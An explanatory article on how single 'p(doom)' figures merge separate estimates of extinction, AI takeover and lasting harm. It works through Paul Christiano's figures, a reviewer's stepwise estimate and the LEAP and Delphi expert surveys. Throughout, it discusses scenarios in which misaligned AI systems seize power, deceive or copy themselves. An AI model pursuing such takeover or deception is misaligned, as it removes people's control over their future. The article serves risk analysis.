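# How AI risk estimates made of several parts are distorted when reported as one number

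## What the estimates measure: extinction, takeover and lasting harm

Many researchers, company heads and forecasters who work on artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the chance that it ends in disaster, usually as a percentage. This estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". What counts as disaster varies with the speaker.

A percentage given for AI risk often has more than one judgment behind it. A person may hold one probability that AI kills everybody, another that AI systems take power, and a third that humanity's future goes wrong in a way nobody can later repair. Splitting a risk up like this is called decomposition. The public mostly sees a headline number, a single percentage that stands in for the whole set. Such numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within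 a decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Hubinger specified the event and the period, but many figures are quoted without either.

### The outcomes and how they overlap

Extinction means the death of every human. An estimate of the chance that most humans die also includes disasters that hundreds of millions of people survive.

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their future, again without necessarily dying. Every takeover disempowers people, but they could also lose control without one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a slow loss of control in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, even if no single system misbehaves.

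An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie call a risk "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and their historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. They reserve "existential" for extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

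Under these definitions, human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but takeover and extinction only partly overlap. AI systems could seize power and leave people alive, in comfort or in misery. States could also fight a war that kills everyone, using weapons that AI helped them design, without any AI system taking power.

| Scenario | Extinction? | AI takeover? | Existential catastrophe? |
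|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power for good; people live on under them | No | Yes | On most definitions |
| AI systems seize power; people win it back some years later | No | Yes | No |
| People use AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small group uses AI to set up a dictatorship that never ends | No | No | Yes |
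| An AI-assisted attack kills a tenth of humanity; civilization recovers | No | No | No |

Someone who asks only about extinction gets an answer about the first and fourth rows. Someone who asks about takeover gets the first three.

### Subjective probability, unions and conditions

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the risk from how often it has happened. The percentages are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects something. Philosophers use them to model a person's state of opinion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares them to a hunch about a sports match. A fan who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning should regard odds of 4 to 1 against it as fair, even if the two sides have never met. The fan would expect a one-dollar bet on the team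 to win four dollars one time in five and lose one dollar four times in five, which breaks even. A p(doom) of 20% is the same kind of estimate. It need not rest on a formal model, and it may change from week to week depending on what the person is thinking about.

A weekend's weather can illustrate the other ideas. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% on Saturday and 30% on Sunday, and the chance that it rains on both days is 20%.

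If the probability of rain on Saturday is 30%, the probability of heavy rain on Saturday cannot be more than 30%, because heavy rain is a kind of rain. Likewise, extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe under the definitions above, so nobody who accepts them can consistently think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe.

The union of two events is the event that at least one of them happens. Here that is rain at some point in the weekend. Adding 30% and 30% would count the weekends with two wet days twice, so the overlap has to come off once:

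P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 30% + 30% − 20% = 40%.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that something else is the case. Say that if it rains on Saturday, there is a 50% chance that the organizers cancel a match, and if it stays dry, a 10% chance. Both figures are conditional. The unconditional probability counts each kind of weather at its own likelihood:

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

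A newspaper that printed "50% chance of cancellation" would be reporting the risk if it rains on Saturday, which is more than double the actual risk. In AI forecasts, the condition is usually the arrival of some very powerful kind of AI.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

The definition of existential catastrophe given above is a working one, and specialists disagree about how to make it exact. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), by a philosopher at Oxford, reviews the candidates, starting with the simplest, the extinction of the human species. This definition needs refining because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, so only premature extinction should count. Even premature extinction need not be a catastrophe if humans were replaced by other beings, perhaps ones they had built, with the intelligence and sentience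 that made humans matter. Greaves adds in a footnote that even non-sentient AI that displaced humanity might go on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives.

So some people don't automatically count human extinction through AI as an existential catastrophe. Most writers object instead that the extinction definition leaves too much out. Greaves lists three examples in which humanity survives: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilization never returns, a worldwide totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent, and climate change that reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

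To take such cases in, one can define the catastrophe by how much value it destroys. A version that looks back from the end of history would count any event that in fact brought about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could then be sure at the time whether a takeover qualified, since it might turn out to be short-lived. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In one form the test is

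E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]).

V is the value of the future, C is the event under examination, and X is immediate, painless extinction, the benchmark. The vertical bar means "given". The fraction α sets how large a loss must be to count, and Greaves suggests that 90% would be suitable but that 50% would also be reasonable.

The choice of α can change an estimate considerably. If the expected value of the future is 100 today, 0 after extinction and 30 under a permanent AI government, then such a takeover destroys 70% of the value. It is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Two people could agree on how good or bad every outcome would be, and both give 10% to extinction and another 10% to a permanent takeover that leaves humanity alive. If one uses an α of 50% and the other uses 90%, the first will report a 20% probability of existential catastrophe and the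 second 10%.

The "given" in the formula causes another problem, because a conditional probability reflects whatever goes along with an event, including things the event didn't cause. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent, while the population still hopes to overthrow it. If people found out, the expected value of the future given their discovery would be very low, so the formula would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened. Greaves's preferred definition therefore replaces ordinary conditioning with an operation that counts only what the event would bring about. It also requires the loss to be permanent.

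The best-known definitions use a different word, "potential". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's 2020 definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves tests the word on a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship leaves it intact. Yet most people who worry about such regimes would want to count this one as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore reads "potential" as expected value, which makes the two approaches equivalent.

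All this assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral philosophers dispute. A simpler objection is that a catastrophe people survive is not about existence at all. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection but keeps the term "existential" for continuity. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has said that on intuition alone he would have counted social collapse as an existential risk, but probably not a future in which humanity never expands beyond the solar system. He thinks it is usually better to name the concrete outcome at issue, such as extinction or takeover.

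### Where "p(doom)" came from and what people mean by it

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members like to state their beliefs as probabilities. In it, the programmer Tim Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause, and cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*. The expression later became shorthand among AI researchers and reached the wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers.

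By then it had no agreed meaning. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed several of the things it can refer to as part of a case for dropping it, and other writers have added to the list. The differences fall under five heads:

- The outcome. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained to its readers. Some include dystopias of any kind.
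- The cause. Some count only AI that pursues goals of its own. AISafety.info notes that others add disasters in which people misuse AI, and King has met speakers who include nuclear war and climate change.
- The period. It may be the next five to ten years, the years to 2040, the next century or two, or all of future time.
- The condition. A figure may assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It may assume superintelligence, which far surpasses them, or it may assume nothing.
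- The standpoint. A person may report what their own reasoning suggests, or what they believe after allowing for the fact that well-informed people disagree.

These choices are largely independent, so they combine into dozens of different questions, and people can disagree about each for different reasons. King points out that one dispute may be about whether language models can lead to AGI, another about how fast AGI would become superintelligence, and another about how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals. Two people who compare percentages may not notice that they are arguing about different things.

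Vladimir Nesov, in a comment under King's post, invented a conversation that shows how this happens. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, by which she means disempowerment. She is not especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob, who takes doom to mean killing, is baffled by her figure and gives his own as 5%. He also expects humans to lose control, with a probability of 95%, but he accepts that as a tradeoff for building AI. Alice concludes that he thinks disempowerment is unlikely. Their forecasts are nearly the same, but they disagree about whether a future under AI control is acceptable. Comparing the two percentages keeps them from discussing that disagreement.

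Nobody has measured well how common Bob's usage is. A participant in an online forum for effective altruism, a movement concerned with risks to humanity's future, ran a small poll on it. Respondents saw a scale of scenarios, from mass suffering and extinction, through bloodless takeovers in which human welfare rises, to a world where everyone gains but inequality grows, and marked the mildest one they would still call doom. Of the 21 who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. One who did argued that even a gentle AI government would greatly reduce the value of the long-term future if it kept people from settling space.

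Twenty-one answers are weak evidence. Even if they had come from a random sample, the true share in the larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to about 90%, and the respondents were instead readers of a specialist forum who chose to reply. The poll does show that even people who regularly talk about p(doom) use the term differently. It also suggests how much the definition can change an estimate. Twelve people estimated the chance that AGI causes mass loss of life, and their median answer was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. The two events are mutually exclusive, so a respondent who gave 15% to each would have a p(doom) of 15% if the term covers only one of them and 30% if it covers both.

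Collections of p(doom) figures set such answers side by side. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, puts them on one scale from 0 to 100%. It includes a note that they should be read with caution because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

An estimate can lose its meaning at several stages, starting with the definition of the event. The forecaster then sets the conditions and the period, and may combine the probabilities of several parts into one. A survey organizer pools the answers of many people, who may have had different events in mind. Then a journalist, an official or another forecaster repeats the result, and can easily leave out what it was a probability of.

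## Why takeover, extinction and irreversible harm cannot be added up

In April 2023 Paul Christiano posted a list of probabilities for different ways in which AI could go badly. He had quoted a few figures on a podcast, and some people had misinterpreted them. The list had three main entries:

- AI takeover: 22%. This is the sum of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds.
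- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. This is the sum of 11% for deaths because of a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy".

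By powerful AI he meant AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete.

A future in which AI systems seize power and kill most people counts as takeover, extinction and irreversible harm, so adding the three estimates would count it three times. The categories must first be divided into outcomes that cannot happen together.

### Rebuilding the list from separate pieces

The total probability of takeover is 22%. The probability of a takeover in which most people die is 11%, so the probability of one that most people survive is also 11%. The 9% and the 15% already exclude takeover. These four parts add up to 46%, which leaves 54% for all other outcomes.

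| Future | Probability | Takeover? | Most people die? | Irreversibly messed up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, and most people live | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some other lasting harm | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| Total of the "yes" rows | | 22% | 20% | 46% |

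The third row rests on the small assumption that the 9% and the 22% don't overlap. Christiano defined the 9% by what kills people, so a future in which a war killed most people before AI systems took power over the survivors could count toward both. But he added the 9% to the 22% as an "additional" probability, so he must have treated the two as separate.

The calculation for the wet weekend used a rule called inclusion-exclusion, which subtracts the overlap once. For takeover and the death of most people, the same rule gives 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%. The first three rows of the table add up to the same answer, 11 + 11 + 9. Adding the two totals gives 42% because it counts the futures in the first row twice.

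Christiano's 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death are not enough to calculate his 31% chance of at least one of them, which also depends on how often they happen together. The chance of at least one would be 22% if every future with mass death were also a takeover, and 42% if none were. If the two events were independent, meaning that neither made the other more or less likely, the overlap would be 22% × 20% = 4.4%, and the chance of at least one would be 37.6%. Christiano's overlap is 11%, two and a half times as large, because he thinks a takeover makes mass death much more likely. On his figures, most people die in half of the takeover futures (11 out of 22) but in only about 12% of the others (9 out of 78).

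Adding all three totals gives 88%, which isn't the probability of anything. The sum includes the first row of the table three times, the second and third rows twice, and the fourth once (33 + 22 + 18 + 15 = 88). Another forecaster could give the same three outcomes 50%, 40% and 70% without contradiction, and the sum would be 160%.

Inclusion-exclusion also works for three events, though it takes more steps. One adds the three probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the part that all three share, since the subtractions have removed it completely:

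22 + 20 + 46 − 11 − 22 − 20 + 11 = 46.

Christiano's last entry includes the other two, so the chance that at least one of the three happens equals the chance of the last, which is the largest of the three totals.

### Six figures from one forecaster

A person looking for Christiano's p(doom) could take any of these from the 2023 list:

- 11%, that an AI takeover kills most people
- 15%, that AI systems built by humans take over
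- 20%, that most people die
- 22%, that AI takes over sooner or later
- 31%, that AI takes over or most people die
- 46%, that humanity's future is irreversibly messed up

The largest of Christiano's estimates is more than four times the smallest, although they all describe the same opinions on the same day. He said that only the 15% estimate was really related to his day job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring to it, let alone to the others.

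Even well-informed readers were mistaken about Christiano's estimate. One of them, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad outcome at 80 to 90%, had thought that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. Christiano's post put it at 46%, so they were about 40 percentage points apart rather than about 60. The same reader asked what to call the 46%, since most of it was not "from AI" as Christiano used the phrase. Takeover makes up 22 points, and the other 24 come from wars, terrorism and human mistakes in a period when AI and other technologies are changing the world very fast. Christiano had written that he wouldn't describe dying from something else in such a period as dying from AI, though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. Somebody suggested the label "x-risk driven by explosive (technological) growth", which is more accurate, but newspapers seem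 unlikely to use it.

More than half of Christiano's 46% also consists of futures that most people survive: 11 points of takeover and 15 of other lasting harm. This affects comparisons with other forecasters. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% that humanity is extinct by 2050. Christiano's total makes him look almost four times as worried as Buterin, but they are much closer on extinction alone. One reader guessed that fewer than 70% of Christiano's mass-death futures would kill literally everyone, which would put his probability of extinction below 14%. That is only a guess, and the periods differ, since Buterin's runs to 2050 and Christiano's starts when powerful AI arrives. Still, the two men seem to disagree mainly about bad futures in which humanity survives. Extinction by 2050 accounts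 for at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom), while extinction would account for only 43% of Christiano's (20 of 46 points) even if every mass-death future killed everyone.

### Where the 2023 list is loose

The arithmetic above takes the entries at face value, but some of them don't quite fit together.

The first problem is what "most humans die" means. Christiano explained that he meant more than half of humanity, which could leave billions alive, yet the breakdown of the 46% lists the 9% for mass death without takeover as an "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked about this, he said he had implicitly treated mass death and extinction as nearly the same, which he thought was "kind of close to true", though he wasn't sure exactly what his view was. If a third of the disasters in that 9% left enough survivors to rebuild everything, three of the nine points would no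 longer be irreversible, and the total would fall from 46% to 43%.

The deadlines don't match either. The 46% covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, but it includes the 7% for a takeover "some day further down the line", which has no deadline. A takeover after those ten years would count toward the 22% but not the 46%. Christiano answered that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. The starting points may also differ, because his 15% includes takeovers that happen before AI has made human thinking obsolete, and so perhaps before the ten years begin.

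Because of this mismatch, the list gives only a minimum for the chance that a takeover would kill most people. This section divided 11 by 22 above to get 50%, but the 11% counts only deaths within ten years, while the 22% counts takeovers at any time. One reader supposed that a further 3% went to takeovers that kill most people after the ten years are up, which would raise the chance to 14 out of 22, or 64%. The true figure depends on a probability that Christiano did not give.

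These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates themselves. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", so even the first digit is doubtful. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. There is little point in arguing over whether his total should be 43% or 46%. But double counting is still an error when the inputs are rough, because adding the probabilities of takeover and mass death counts any future with both of them twice.

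### The remaining 54%

The last row of the table would mean a 54% chance that things go well only if every future were either good or irreversibly bad, and one forum commenter objected that this is clearly false. The commenter's example was a dictatorship that AI keeps stable, in which a single immortal human holds all political power. Such a world is not going well, but whether it is beyond repair depends on how one person's mind changes over thousands of years, which nobody knows. People seem to become slightly more agreeable with age, and the commenter suggested that ten thousand years with the classics might make even a tyrant virtuous.

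The commenter then imagined a future with a 10% chance of lasting utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years of tyranny, after which the same odds apply again. Utopia almost certainly arrives eventually, so the future isn't irreversibly bad, but the average wait is nine rounds of tyranny, or 9,000 years. Someone told there was no risk of irreversible harm might want to hurry toward this future, when the sensible response would be to slow down and look for better odds.

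Another participant, replying to Christiano with rough estimates, left room for the unexpected. They gave 24% to takeover, 31% to doom, 36% to a fine outcome and 33% to something that fits none of these categories. The four figures add up to 124% because takeover is a part of doom. Without it they come to 100%. The participant had first set aside a third for outcomes that nobody has a good category for. Of the remaining 67%, a tenth went to catastrophic misuse of AI. The rest was split 40 to 60 between AI taking over first and people solving the alignment problem first, that is, learning to make AI systems want what people want. The calculation is:

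- misuse: 67% × 0.1 ≈ 7%
- takeover: 67% × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%
- fine: 67% × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 36%

Most readers would take a headline number of 31% to mean a 69% chance of a good outcome, but this forecaster put that chance at 36%. Christiano's list has no category for good outcomes, so his remaining 54% includes good futures, mediocre ones, long but temporary disasters, and whatever goes wrong after the ten years.

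### What Christiano said in November 2026

The 2023 list is now out of date. In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". When asked, in effect, how high, he said it was hard to say, but "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower, because he hoped governments would slow development.

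A few days later, on a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of takeover over a shorter period, the next year, at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, included only the first estimate.

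These figures can't be added to each other, since the next year is part of the next three. Nor do they show that his estimate has doubled from the old 22%, which covered takeover at any time and allowed for people's efforts to prevent it. The coin flip covers three years and assumes that nobody slows down. His definition of takeover has also shifted a little. In 2023 Christiano defined it as a world governed by AI systems in which people had failed to instill their values or much concern for helping them. In Toronto he described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots", and said that an ordinary person, or Donald Trump, could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Taken literally, only the newer wording would include a benevolent AI government that nobody could remove.

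The new estimate of roughly 10% for a takeover next year implies at least that much for takeover overall, because a takeover next year is one kind of takeover. This minimum is consistent with the 22% of 2023. The clearest change is in the timing. Christiano told Patel that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a pretty severe one over the next 6 to 12 months.

Christiano's recent remarks about deaths are harder to turn into numbers. According to Wells, he called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterward. In a September statement that Axios quoted, he wrote that if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence, "then most people could die". He gave no figure for the chance that most people die within three years. Multiplying the coin flip by the 50% from the 2023 list would give 25%, but this would combine a new conditional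 estimate with an old ratio that was itself only a minimum.

He also told the Toronto audience that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". The most likely cause of death can still be less likely than all the other causes combined. If a listener had a 30% chance of dying from an AI accident and no more than a 20% chance of dying from any other single cause, the claim would be true for that listener even though they had a 70% chance of dying from something else.

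### When two figures may be added: 2.6% and 8%

The estimates in a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raise the same problem in a milder form. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The reviewer disagrees and gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with what people want) kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer also estimates a chance of perhaps 8% that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" in the near future.

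Christiano's list divides the future into outcomes, whose probabilities add once they no longer overlap. The reviewer got the 2.6% by dividing a single story into steps, whose probabilities multiply. Five things could prevent the disaster:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Roughly the current training methods turn out to be good enough (70%).
- If they don't, more sophisticated methods work (70%).
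- If those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut the AI down (60%).
- If nobody does, the AI still can't kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Disaster requires all five to fail, so the reviewer multiplies the chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

The multiplication is valid because each percentage is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. That condition is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. If simple training failed because alignment is a very hard problem, the sophisticated methods would probably be more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% would double the result to 5.2%.

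The reviewer's phrase "in other ways" suggests that the 2.6% and the 8% were meant to be separate, one covering misaligned AI and the other people misusing AI. If so, they can be added to give 10.6%. But the categories could overlap. A dictator might use AI to disempower everyone else permanently and later lose control of the AI, which then kills everyone. This future could count toward the 2.6%, the 8% or both, depending on whether one looks at the first disaster or the last. The overlap can't exceed 2.6%, so the chance of at least one of the two outcomes is between 8% and 10.6%. That range is 2.6 points wide, compared with twenty points for Christiano's 22% and 20%.

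The time limits cause more trouble because the reviewer restricted the 8% to the near future but set no date for the 2.6%. The sum would therefore describe misalignment at any time or misuse soon, which is an odd combination. "Roughly 10%, mostly from misuse" would be a fair summary if it came with a warning about the different time limits. The reviewer's use of "p(doom)" encourages people to quote the 2.6% alone, which would leave out about three quarters of the danger the reviewer sees.

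The reviewer's description of the 2.6% also changes during the review. At first it covers killing or disempowering everyone, but after the multiplication the reviewer calls the figure a credence in "extinction from misalignment", which is narrower. The wider description fits the calculation, because the last of the five steps mentions disempowerment as well as killing. Neither description covers what the reviewer considers the more pressing threat, a future that turns out much less good than it could have been.

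## How the threshold for "catastrophe" and the list of risks set the number

The probability of a disaster depends on how large it has to be before it counts. In the early summer of 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster at least as large as a plane crash by 2050. In the same survey, they estimated about a 2% chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. News reports use "catastrophe" for events throughout this range.

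### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

Both figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute described in *Introducing LEAP*. It regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

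In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

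Another question in the same wave concerned a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, within a period of five years. That is over 800 million people at today's population. The experts' overall estimates, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives, were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. (The panel also made forecasts that assume slow or rapid AI progress.)

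Anything that kills 800 million people also kills at least 50, so the larger disaster cannot be more likely. When the minimum death toll rises from 50 to 800 million, the median probability falls from 62% to about 2%. About 60 of those 62 percentage points therefore belong to disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. This subtraction is rough, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. The answers also don't show how those 60 points divide between accidents that kill 50 people and disasters that kill 50 million.

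The same expert may think that AI will probably cause a major disaster by 2050 and that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, if "catastrophe" means something much worse than a major disaster. Changing the threshold can also bring very different estimates much closer together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The organizers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years: major declines in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. The much longer period must account for part of the change, but the skeptics clearly did not think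 that AI was harmless.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The survey behind many of the year's headlines about AI catastrophe used a different kind of threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team came from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

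The experts considered 24 risks, from scams and biased decisions to weapons. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. One expert on discrimination, for example, put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic".

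Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The full scale covered ten areas of harm, and if a risk could cause several kinds, the experts were to go by the most severe, according to MIT FutureTech's notes on a chart of the results. A global loss of privacy that killed nobody therefore belonged in the same category as a pandemic that killed millions. Each of the 24 figures is already the probability of a union, because it counts a catastrophe in any of these areas.

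The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations, the estimates were lower for every risk, but none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
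| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" here means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive, manipulate, hack, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident.

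### Uneven thresholds and an arbitrary line

LEAP and the Delphi study both set a financial threshold of $100 billion, but LEAP pairs it with 50 deaths and the Delphi study with a million. That is $2 billion per death in LEAP and $100,000 in the Delphi study. A more recent project of the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equivalent, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi study's financial threshold. The Delphi study's threshold for "catastrophe" is therefore much easier to reach through financial damage than through deaths, while the reverse is true of LEAP's threshold. An AI accident that killed 60 people would be a major harm event in LEAP but only "substantial", the middle of five levels, in the Delphi study.

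The financial threshold may be even easier to reach than it looks. LEAP's question was about a single event, but the Delphi question was about how much harm each risk would cause over five years. An expert could reasonably have added up many small losses and reached the threshold at $20 billion a year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although only the part that AI caused would count. The Delphi researchers had run into this problem in a pilot. They first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it tenfold because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, where a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

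Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also write that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, for instance because money was easy to count. If two experts both gave a 15% probability to a catastrophe from power centralization, one could have been thinking of a global dictatorship and the other of a costly monopoly.

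Another footnote describes the 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold", and says that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. A different panel could also move some risks across the line. The average for false information is 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how far the average might vary between similar panels, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

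The threshold matters more in the study's discussion, where the researchers write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeated this. The study's figures don't separate a loss of $100 billion from a million deaths, though a society may reasonably tolerate a 10% chance of the first but not of the second.

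The count of 18 also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. If they had split the weapons and cyberattacks category into three, and the experts had given each part 8%, none would have reached the threshold and the count would have fallen to 17, with the danger unchanged. If the survey had instead asked about the seven broader domains that contain the 24 risks, the count would have been out of seven. The percentages would also have been higher if the experts were consistent, since a domain is at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as any risk within it. The study's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless puts "18 of 24" at the top of its findings. The marketing news site PPC Land, in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, called the finding "precise".

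The categories also overlap. The researchers say in a footnote that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. According to the footnote, the list's compilers put each risk under its most relevant heading, without treating the headings as mutually exclusive. The study's supplementary material, however, describes the list as designed to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. The footnote is more convincing, because the definitions of both risks mention weapons development and cyberattacks. Similarly, when Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chances of various events that could lead to an existential catastrophe, one commenter said it was unclear whether wars caused by AI also counted under AI.

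### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A government would probably want to know how likely AI is to cause any catastrophe at all by 2030. The Delphi study doesn't answer this. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are likely correlated. The 24 separate figures only set limits on it. For any list of events,

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is higher.

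The total must be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. It would be exactly 21.5% if all the other catastrophes happened only in futures where dangerous capabilities also caused one.

The total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks, and it equals that sum if no two catastrophes happen in the same future. Ten risks of 10% each would then make a catastrophe certain. Eighteen such risks add up to 180%, so the only upper limit on the total is 100%.

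Many people would instead treat the risks as independent, like separate rolls of a die. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, each has a 90% chance of not causing one, and the chance that none of them does is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 1 − 0.15 = 85%.

This calculation leaves out that five of the 18 risks have published figures well above 10%: 21.5%, 21%, 18%, 16.6% and 12.8%. If the other 13 are at 10%, the six risks outside this group are at 5%, and all the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 93%.

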